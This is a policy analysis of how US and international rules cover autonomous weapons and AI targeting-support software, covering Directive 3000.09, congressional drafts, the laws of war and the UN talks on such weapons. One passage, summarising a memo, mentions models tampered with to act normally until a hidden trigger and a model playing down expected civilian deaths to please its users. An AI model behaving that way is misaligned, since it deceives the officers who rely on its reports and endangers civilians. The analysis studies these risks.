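Another solution is to keep the pilot's link to the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Russia did this, and Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian AI executive, told Euromaidan Press that it proved far more effective than AI targeting. Cables have drawbacks, but they let the pilot watch the target until impact and turn the drone away if a civilian appears.

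## The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from an operator. A drone that aborts its attack when time runs out would comply with this rule. The directive's rules depend on whether a person or a weapon selects the target, so they do not cover software that only recommends one.

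### Who selects the target

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from a person. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which let an operator stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and point out possible targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, provided that the operator decides what to attack.

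The table applies these definitions to five systems.

| System | What a person selects | Category | Senior review required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, defending a base against missiles | No individual target, but the crew can halt an engagement | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, exempt as local defence |
| Drone with terminal guidance | One vehicle | Semi-autonomous | No |
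| Drone that searches an area for any air defence launcher | A place and a type of target | Autonomous | Yes |
| Landmine | A place | Outside the directive | No |
| Maven's target list | Each target, from the list | Outside the directive | No |

A "specific target group" means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not every tank of a certain model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hard case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one. If they may, a weapon that does much of its own searching could count as semi-autonomous and avoid senior review.

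A weapon's category also depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The armed forces could move the same drone into a stricter category just by changing that procedure.

### Human judgment and senior review

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. A commander's decision about where and when to release a weapon may be enough, even if nobody approves each shot.

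CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. CSIS was describing the 2012 version, but the 2023 text doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop" either. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That is wrong in the usual sense of the term, because the directive explicitly allows supervised weapons that fire without approval.

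Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, whether the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has passed a legal review. Before fielding, they also check the operators' training and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behavior. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the process in cases of urgent military need.

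The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, though they still need testing, training and a legal review. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. The directive thus waives its strictest check when an enemy attack limits the time to decide. It has no comparable rule for when commanders set the pace themselves, such as a limit on how many targets a staff may approve in a day.

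Defensive weapons covered by the exemption can still be dangerous. Patriot would probably have qualified for it in 2003, when it shot down two friendly aircraft. Many proposed uses of AI fall outside the exemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts a serious case for autonomy in military systems, but warns against extending autonomous targeting from air defence to ground operations and cities. Trained software can behave unpredictably in conditions that differ from its training.

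### The 2026 update

In early June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update Directive 3000.09. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon finished it on time. The 2023 text is therefore the latest confirmed version.

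Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would rush out a policy without thinking through its consequences. Michael Horowitz, the former official who oversaw the 2023 update, was less worried because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still saw a chance for Congress to write into law that people must have a central role in decisions to use force.

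The directive is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. In a June letter to Congress, *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that federal law does not clearly stop AI weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control.

### Why a recommendation falls outside

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Suppose an army uses the same image recognition program in two places. On an armed drone, the program marks possible rocket launchers on the pilot's screen. The drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, so the army must test it under realistic conditions, give the pilot an understandable display and train the pilot in the system's limits. At a headquarters, the program searches satellite images and gives an officer a list of 1,000 launchers. The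 officer approves targets from the list, and missiles fly to their coordinates. Only the missiles are weapons here, so the directive sets no requirements for the program.

If the officer approves 990 of the 1,000 recommendations, the program has largely decided what the army attacks. Removing the approval step would change only ten strikes, though those ten matter a great deal if one of the buildings is a school. It would also leave the program and the missiles to select and engage targets together, which would make them an autonomous weapon that needs two senior reviews. The officer's approval keeps the program outside the directive, even if the officer never rejects anything.

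The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. A program that puts a launcher on a strike list arguably does that, but the definition has no effect if the program is not part of a weapon.

### A proposal to cover decision support

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, argues for closing this gap. It says that software may not preserve human judgment even if it does not itself use force, because it shapes the options before a person considers them. The memo also describes failures of advanced AI that an ordinary software test might miss. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until it meets a hidden trigger. A model could also play down expected civilian deaths because its users want to go ahead with a strike. Researchers have seen these kinds of failure in experiments,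 but the memo does not show that they have occurred in military operations.

The memo makes four recommendations.

| Recommendation | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 to make people accountable | Name one person who answers for each engagement; have people carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle; keep logs and readable records of the AI's reasoning; require a legal review of the software |
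| Invest in reliability and security | Test more systems now, before the Pentagon completes its standard assessment method; develop tools that find tampering; simulate battles with time pressure and a risk of escalation |
| Set standards for buying software | Require resistance to manipulation and reasoning records that people can read; make suppliers declare which parts of a system they cannot interpret |
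| Train staff | Teach operators, commanders and technicians how these systems fail and what to do about it |

Reviewing every target at each stage would address the gap most directly, but it would take the most time. If 1,000 targets each get ten minutes at three stages, the reviews take 500 hours, or a ten-hour shift for 50 people. A force that chooses when to start a campaign could set aside that time. But the memo sets no minimum time or standard of evidence, so a hurried command could call a twenty-second glance a careful review.

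Naming an accountable officer gives that person a reason to slow down. If the officer has no power over staffing or the pace of strikes, naming them helps less and could make them a scapegoat. Hawley thought the Army had treated its Patriot officer unfairly in much the same way after the loss of the Hornet. Records of an AI's reasoning could help investigators if they show how it actually reached its answer. They would not reveal that a database entry was outdated unless they included the entry's date.

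### Are the existing rules enough?

Some officials see no gap in responsibility. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". ABC 17 News explains that the law of armed conflict requires commanders to limit civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use, and that military lawyers advise them. On this view, a commander who orders a bad strike is responsible whether the wrong information came from a program, an analyst or an old map. Special approval for software might even weaken that responsibility if officers took it as a guarantee of reliable output.

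A broad rule could also cover too much. A weather forecast made with machine learning can affect which weapon an officer chooses, but few people would want three senior officials to approve it. Long approvals could delay tools that protect civilians, such as a program that checks a target list for schools. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight by Congress, but he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that controls could lead to missed opportunities and would be hard to loosen quickly enough as the technology improves.

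These are good arguments against treating every program as a weapon, but they do not show that existing rules are sufficient. Command responsibility determines who answers for a strike, but a commander can be fully responsible and still lack the information to prevent a mistake, such as how often a program is wrong in snow or how many reviewers a list of 1,000 targets needs.

Military procedures are also still being developed. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, has published draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet include them. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni and therefore a weak source, reports that new Pentagon doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output but offers no ethical guidelines.

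### What Congress has proposed

Both chambers of Congress have put rules for military AI into their drafts of the annual defence bill for 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

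The House draft would order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, calls this a "big change". He says planners now ask software which targets to attack and what to attack them with. Those decisions used to involve many specialists who could check one another.

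The table draws mainly on Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares the two drafts.

| | Senate draft | House draft |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and AI that influences decisions on force |
| Method | Writes requirements into law | Orders the Pentagon to update its directive |
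| Human role | People must be able to supervise, intervene in or end a system's use of force | The update must cover human responsibility and intervention |
| Training | Staff learn to question and override AI output | The update must cover training |
| Records | Data and logic of target selection; a store of incidents | The update must make systems auditable; a separate programme collects incidents |
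| Time for each review | No minimum | No minimum |

The House wording fits Maven better. The Senate's main test was written for weapons, and a program that only produces a list uses no force for an officer to end. The Senate draft's requirement to train staff to question AI output is more useful for decision support. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check whether systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

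Several senators had proposed more specific safeguards in separate bills. Adam Schiff's bill would require tests in settings with a realistic number of civilians. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain results to a person for extra review. Elissa Slotkin's would ban lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive that ban only in extraordinary circumstances and if the weapon made no more errors than trained operators. The Senate draft contains a similar ban without a waiver and would also prohibit using AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

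Just Security's comparison finds that none of the proposals deals with the pace and scale of AI-assisted operations, or defines how much time and information a reviewer needs. A fixed minimum review time would be hard to set, because ten minutes is too long when responding to an incoming missile and may be too short when deciding whether to strike a building in a city. Congress could instead require each command to record how many recommendations its staff reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many recommendations were rejected. Investigators could use these records to tell whether approval had become a formality.

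None of these provisions is certain to become law. Negotiators from the two chambers have to agree on a final text, which usually comes to a vote in December or January.

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of House members, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), named decision support systems as well as autonomous targeting. The five witnesses included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston. According to Oliverio, witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Human Rights Watch had noted in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a June briefing for UN talks, that armed forces were already using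 AI in decisions about whom to target and how to weigh harm to civilians.

### Anthropic's attempt to set limits by contract

A supplier can also try to limit what its customers do, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. The company argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and said a private company should not decide which military operations are acceptable.

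In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms and signed a contract with OpenAI, a competitor. Anthropic challenged its designation as a "supply chain risk" in court. A ruling in Anthropic's favour could remove the designation but would not require the Pentagon to accept the terms.

Each side had a reasonable concern. Anthropic knows its model's weaknesses better than a customer does, and it can write a contract faster than Congress can pass a law. But voters cannot remove a company's executives, and commanders would find it hard to plan if every supplier set different restrictions. Anthropic's condition was also stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows fully autonomous weapons that pass senior review.

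One company's refusal has limited effect if its competitors agree to supply the same service. In a sworn statement in June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described the use of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in the Iran war. According to Just Security, the officer said Grok had contributed to work in Maven that helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose. The Senate draft would restrict some of the same uses as Anthropic's terms, including certain kinds of domestic surveillance, but its ban on autonomous lethal force is weaker because it applies only where "appropriate" human judgment is missing.

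Like the directive, Anthropic's condition on weapons did not cover Claude's work in Maven. To limit that work, a contract would need terms on how people check the output, such as a requirement to re-examine the evidence before each strike. Without access to records that are usually classified, the supplier could not tell whether the military was following those terms.

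## International law and the UN talks

Neither the Pentagon's directive nor Anthropic's contract terms covered software that only recommends targets. The law of armed conflict still applies when such software is used, because that law governs attacks and the people who plan and approve them, whatever tools they use. An officer who approves a target from Maven's list has the same legal duties as one who found it on a paper map. No treaty specifies how long an officer should take to carry out those duties.

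### What the law requires before a strike

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but lawyers widely regard the rules discussed here as customary law that binds every state. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, explains what these rules require.

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A record that was correct ten years ago therefore does not establish that a building is a military objective now. If there is doubt about whether a school or similar place is serving the enemy's forces,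 the attacker must presume that it is not.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a genuine military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

The duty of precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and take "constant care" to spare them throughout the operation.

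Verifying the target has to come before calculating proportionality. The law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue in *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that states increasingly turn to proportionality and neglect precautions, which take more time. If an officer's screen shows two expected civilian deaths and a limit of five, the officer may approve the strike within seconds. But if the building is a clinic, attacking it is unlawful even if no deaths are expected.

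Software can help with verification. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war, notes that commanders must assess information from all available sources and that a program may process more of it than a staff can. But the ICRC considers a single program's output unlikely to be a sufficient basis for deciding that an object is a lawful target.

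### May an attacker rely on its own haste?

Several weapons treaties define feasible precautions as those practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. According to Just Security, the standard varies with the operational environment and the resources and time available. A crew with one minute before a missile lands therefore has to check only what it can in that minute.

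No article of the protocol specifically covers cases where the attacker set the pace. If the feasibility of a check depended only on the reviewer's remaining time, a force could reduce its legal duty by adding targets or removing staff. Ten reviewers with 100 targets and an eight-hour shift have 48 minutes for each target. If their commander adds 900 targets, they have less than five minutes for each. A check that was feasible in the morning could stop being feasible by the afternoon, even though the enemy and the buildings were the same.

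Two legal duties count against this reading. The duty to verify applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who approve it, so it covers the commander who chose the number of targets. The duty of constant care also applies throughout planning. A lawyer can therefore ask whether the pace itself was reasonable, as well as whether the reviewer did well at that pace.

Amoroso and colleagues come closest to addressing haste that an attacker creates. They distinguish "inherent" scarcity of time, as in nuclear warning, from "induced" scarcity, which superiors create by pressing people to keep up with a machine. They conclude that the targeting practice reported from Gaza violated the duty of precaution, but they do not propose a general rule about such haste.

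Commanders have a serious counterargument, because speed can be a military consideration too. Destroying aircraft before they take off may save many lives, and the law does not require a country to postpone a war until it has more analysts. The most defensible answer is to ask, for each target, what the attacker would have lost by waiting. An attacker could then cite urgency to justify a hurried strike on a launcher that was about to fire, but not on a warehouse that would have been just as useful to destroy the next day.

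### The Minab strike as a legal case

The school in Minab is a good test because it was a fixed building that the United States could photograph from space. The table summarises Just Security's conclusions, which it reached while the military's inquiry was at an early stage.

| Question | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Was the building a military objective? | No | It had been a school, separate from the base, for about a decade |
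| Did the strike violate distinction? | On its face, yes | The target must actually be military, though US doctrine accepts a reasonable mistake made in good faith |
| Was it disproportionate? | Uncertain | Officers who believed the building was empty would have expected few deaths, but they had not checked that belief adequately |
| Did planners take feasible precautions? | No | They used data that were years out of date, although public images showed a school |
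| Was it a war crime? | Unlikely on the evidence then available | Prosecutors would need to prove intent and knowledge |
| Could someone face a court martial? | Possibly | Negligence is enough for dereliction of duty |

Failing to verify the target is a violation separate from hitting a school. Haste is a weak defence because the commanders had set their own deadline. A better defence is that staff had reviewed the target again after 2019, so planners might reasonably have trusted their work. But according to the later reports of bypassed warnings, the databases showed that the entry needed updating. A reasonable commander who saw such a warning would have had a specific reason to doubt the entry.

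American procedure also puts military lawyers at each level of the targeting process. Just Security points out that the lawyers would not have found the error if they had reviewed the same outdated classification. A lawyer can judge whether attacking a naval building is lawful, but needs other evidence to learn that the building is a school.

According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and began calling parents, and the second missile then hit that room. If officers had time to reassess the target between the strikes, the duty of constant care required them to do so. If less than a minute passed, as a surviving teacher recalled, they could have done little, and the decision to send several missiles would have to be judged on what planners knew before launch.

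The reported warnings strengthen the case for dereliction of duty more than the case for a war crime, because an officer who knows that a record is old does not necessarily know that the site it describes is a school. But some courts have applied a lower standard than Just Security does. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and overriding a warning is easier to present as recklessness than as intent. This may help explain why a UN mission later found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

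A court martial for dereliction could try only members of the armed forces, not a civilian analyst or a defence secretary. Prosecutors would also have to link the failure to a particular person, which is hard if dozens of people handled the entry over several years and nobody recorded what each of them saw.

### How approval can become empty

Writing with different co-authors, Dorsey has argued that the speed and scale of AI-assisted targeting combine with people's mental habits to weaken human judgment. Speed or scale may be manageable alone. An officer with one minute and one target can concentrate on it, and a staff with 1,000 targets can review them well in a month. If the list is long and the deadline is short, the officer needs a shortcut, and the easiest one is to accept what the machine displays.

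The ICRC warns that a complex program may merge several analyses that people used to do separately. An officer then sees one finished plan and can only approve or refuse it, so the decision becomes whether to trust the system.

Amoroso and colleagues add two reasons why people may accept a system's recommendation. A recommendation on a screen is easy to see, but contrary evidence takes effort to find, and people tend to judge by what is in front of them. Officers may also fear being blamed if they override the system and are wrong, whereas if they follow it they can blame the machine. This fear could affect even officers who distrust machines, as many participants did in the tests of soldiers and cadets.

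Human approval works as a check only if officers approve correct recommendations more often than wrong ones. Suppose 10 percent of a program's recommendations are wrong, and officers approve 99 percent of the correct ones and 98 percent of the wrong ones. Of the targets they approve, 9.9 percent are wrong, so their review barely lowers the error rate even though a person has approved every strike.

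The Lieber Institute's article also argues that AI can increase the number of things an army considers targetable, because it treats statistical associations as evidence. For example, a vehicle that moves unusually may be added to a target list even though nobody has seen a weapon in it. More targets leave less time to review each one, and the evidence also becomes harder to assess. The article gives no measurements of how often this happens.

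### Human error and the reasonable commander

People also make mistakes in haste without AI. The crew of USS Vincennes misreported an airliner's altitude, and outdated maps led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A fair comparison is therefore between people with and without the software under the same time pressure. If people make fewer mistakes with it, refusing to use it could harm civilians.

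The argument that more accurate software reduces harm from errors is sound for a fixed number of strikes but weaker if the software also increases that number. If an army makes 100 strikes with an error rate of 5 percent, it hits five wrong targets. If software cuts the rate to 2 percent but lets the army make 1,000 strikes, it hits 20. The army may still have a lawful reason for each additional strike, but it cannot claim that better accuracy reduced the total harm from errors.

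Amoroso and colleagues argue that Israel violated distinction and proportionality because Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10 percent of cases, so using it meant accepting the "virtual certainty" of attacking people Israel was not allowed to attack. However, any large campaign will almost certainly include mistakes. An army that errs in only one strike in 1,000 has a 99 percent chance of making at least one mistake in 5,000 strikes. The certainty of some mistakes therefore cannot by itself make a method unlawful. The stronger objection to the reported use of Lavender is that the army could have reduced the errors by checking more evidence about each person, but dropped that check.

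The legal standard also depends on the information commanders had at the time, not on what investigators learn later. This protects commanders who make reasonable mistakes, and without it few officers could approve an attack. But it also covers how commanders sought that information. Commanders who receive a list of 1,000 names can be expected to ask how often such lists are wrong, how old the data are and what their staff checked. As officers learn more about how AI fails, commanders who do not ask these questions will find it harder to appear reasonable.

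### Proposals for a better review

Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with decision support and derive three options for governments. They can add decision support to existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the comparison could justify any of these, so the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed, apply what they have learned about human oversight of autonomous weapons, and fund research on the problems unique to decision support.

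The existing talks have experienced diplomats, but broadening their subject would give opponents more to object to. A separate process could concentrate on how people review advice, but it might take years and would strain small delegations. Taking no specific approach would burden armed forces least, but each would have to interpret "feasible" for itself. None of the three recommendations would slow a strike, so they would have little military downside unless they led to stricter rules.

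The ICRC says users should be able to understand a program's output, challenge it and compare it with another source. It also says they should have enough time to deliberate, but sets no minimum. It recommends considering "tactical patience", which means slowing down to reduce civilian casualties, and cites US Army guidance from 2016 that recognised the technique.

Amoroso and colleagues propose extending meaningful human control from weapons to software recommendations. Decision-makers would have to be able to assess whether the program's perceptions are true, form an informed judgment of its advice, evaluate the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out what they do not accept. To make this possible, they propose designing software around human limits, assigning responsibilities clearly along the chain of command, and training people in "reflective skepticism". The software could slow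 down the most serious decisions or warn when users seem to rely on it too much.

The table translates these ideas into practical measures. The figures and examples are illustrative.

| Measure | Who comes closest to proposing it | What it could require | Main military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | ICRC, without a number | 30 minutes for each planned target | Twenty reviewers working ten hours could clear only 400 targets a day |
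| Slower tempo | ICRC | Postponing targets that pose no immediate threat | The enemy may move, hide or repair equipment |
| A second source | ICRC | A recent drone or satellite image of each target | Fewer drones and satellites for finding new threats |
| Pauses in the software | Amoroso and colleagues | An extra step before a strike that endangers many civilians | Lost seconds, which could be fatal under an imposed deadline |
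| Training | ICRC, Amoroso and colleagues | Exercises with planted errors | Staff time, and some correct advice rejected |
| Records of each review | None of the three in detail | Saving what the reviewer saw, how old it was and how long the review took | Little time, but enemies could learn a lot from stolen records |

The time needed to check targets against a second source depends on the force's equipment. If a drone needs two hours to reach a target, observe it and move on, 20 drones would need 50 hours to check 500 targets. Satellite images would be quicker to collect, but could miss people who arrived after the satellite passed. A force could therefore reserve the drones for places where civilians are likely to be present.

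A minimum review time is easier to enforce but less useful by itself, because an officer can leave a file open for half an hour without reading it. Records do not force anyone to slow down, but investigators could use them to see whether reviewers looked at evidence from outside the program. Records would also help identify who was responsible, a point on which the possible dereliction case over Minab is weak.

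Training will probably not be enough unless orders change too. Officers who have learned to question software cannot do so effectively if their commander wants 1,000 approvals by morning. Amoroso and colleagues recognise this pressure from superiors and would put their measures into regulations, ideally through a treaty or, if states cannot agree on one, through national doctrines and military manuals. Those rules would need an exception for deadlines that commanders do not control, because an air defence crew may have no time for a deliberate pause.

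### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Its expert group has been drafting possible elements of an agreement since 2024. According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

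American and Russian diplomats weakened the report on the last day, according to a Washington Post investigation that Tan (2026) summarised for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. In a closed meeting, they secured the removal of requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. The two countries each had about ten lawyers there, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also relays the finding about human review.

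If the deleted requirement had covered every target, it would in effect have banned weapons that select their own targets, including automatic air defences. This is a plausible reason to oppose the requirement, but it does not explain why weapons should be allowed to be unpredictable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still describes the remaining text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

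The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November. In October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a treaty negotiated within a year. The conference considered a slower proposal with a deadline of 2028, and the proposal's wording changed as the session ran into Saturday morning. The table is based on Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

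| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

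Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" even after the promise of a treaty had been removed from the text. The conference adopted the weaker mandate on 21 November. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

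The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Diplomats now have to produce a text instead of only discussing one, but the countries that blocked a binding mandate can do so again in 2028.

### Does the UN text cover recommendations?

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's draft from December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that finds, chooses and attacks a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Maven's list does not fit this description because a person chooses the target and orders the strike, so the UN draft has much the same gap as the American directive.

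The draft nevertheless says states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", which is the central problem of decision support. Because of the definition, this would apply to people such as a commander who decides to activate an autonomous weapon or an operator who can switch it off, but not to an officer who reviews 200 recommendations a day. In early September, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging delegates to keep the draft's references to bias, and it is unclear whether the line on automation bias survived the final cuts.

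Other parts of the draft could serve as models for rules on decision support. It calls for interfaces that people can understand and training in a system's limits. It also proposes limits on what types of targets an autonomous weapon can attack by itself, where, for how long and how many times. An equivalent limit for decision support would cap how many recommendations a staff of a given size could approve in a day.

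The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a stricter limit on targets, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can stop being military targets, like a civilian bus that carries soldiers one day and ordinary passengers the next. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary building that was once part of a naval base. But the limit would not have protected the school in Minab, because people ordered that strike and the proposal covers only autonomous weapons. The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because such weapons might attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

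### The Political Declaration and the major powers

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general, including decision support. It calls for training that helps users understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no minimum time or evidence for a review, so a country could train its officers as promised and still give them only twenty seconds to review each target.

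According to Jurist, the United States favoured voluntary rules in Geneva, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Before the conference, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported for Reuters, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that both were expected to oppose binding talks. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises the Guardian, adds that Israel opposed a timetable for a binding agreement. France and Germany were among 50 countries that asked for a strict negotiating mandate, but the United Kingdom did not back their statement.

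China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but not on developing them. In 2022 it proposed a narrow definition of unacceptable weapons. One of the criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would restrict little of what they are building.

Countries that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the CCW so that Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this and completed a treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and a treaty on military AI might also lack the countries with the most advanced systems. An AI treaty could still bind their allies, some of which share targeting data with them, and its members could choose to cover AI recommendations from the beginning.
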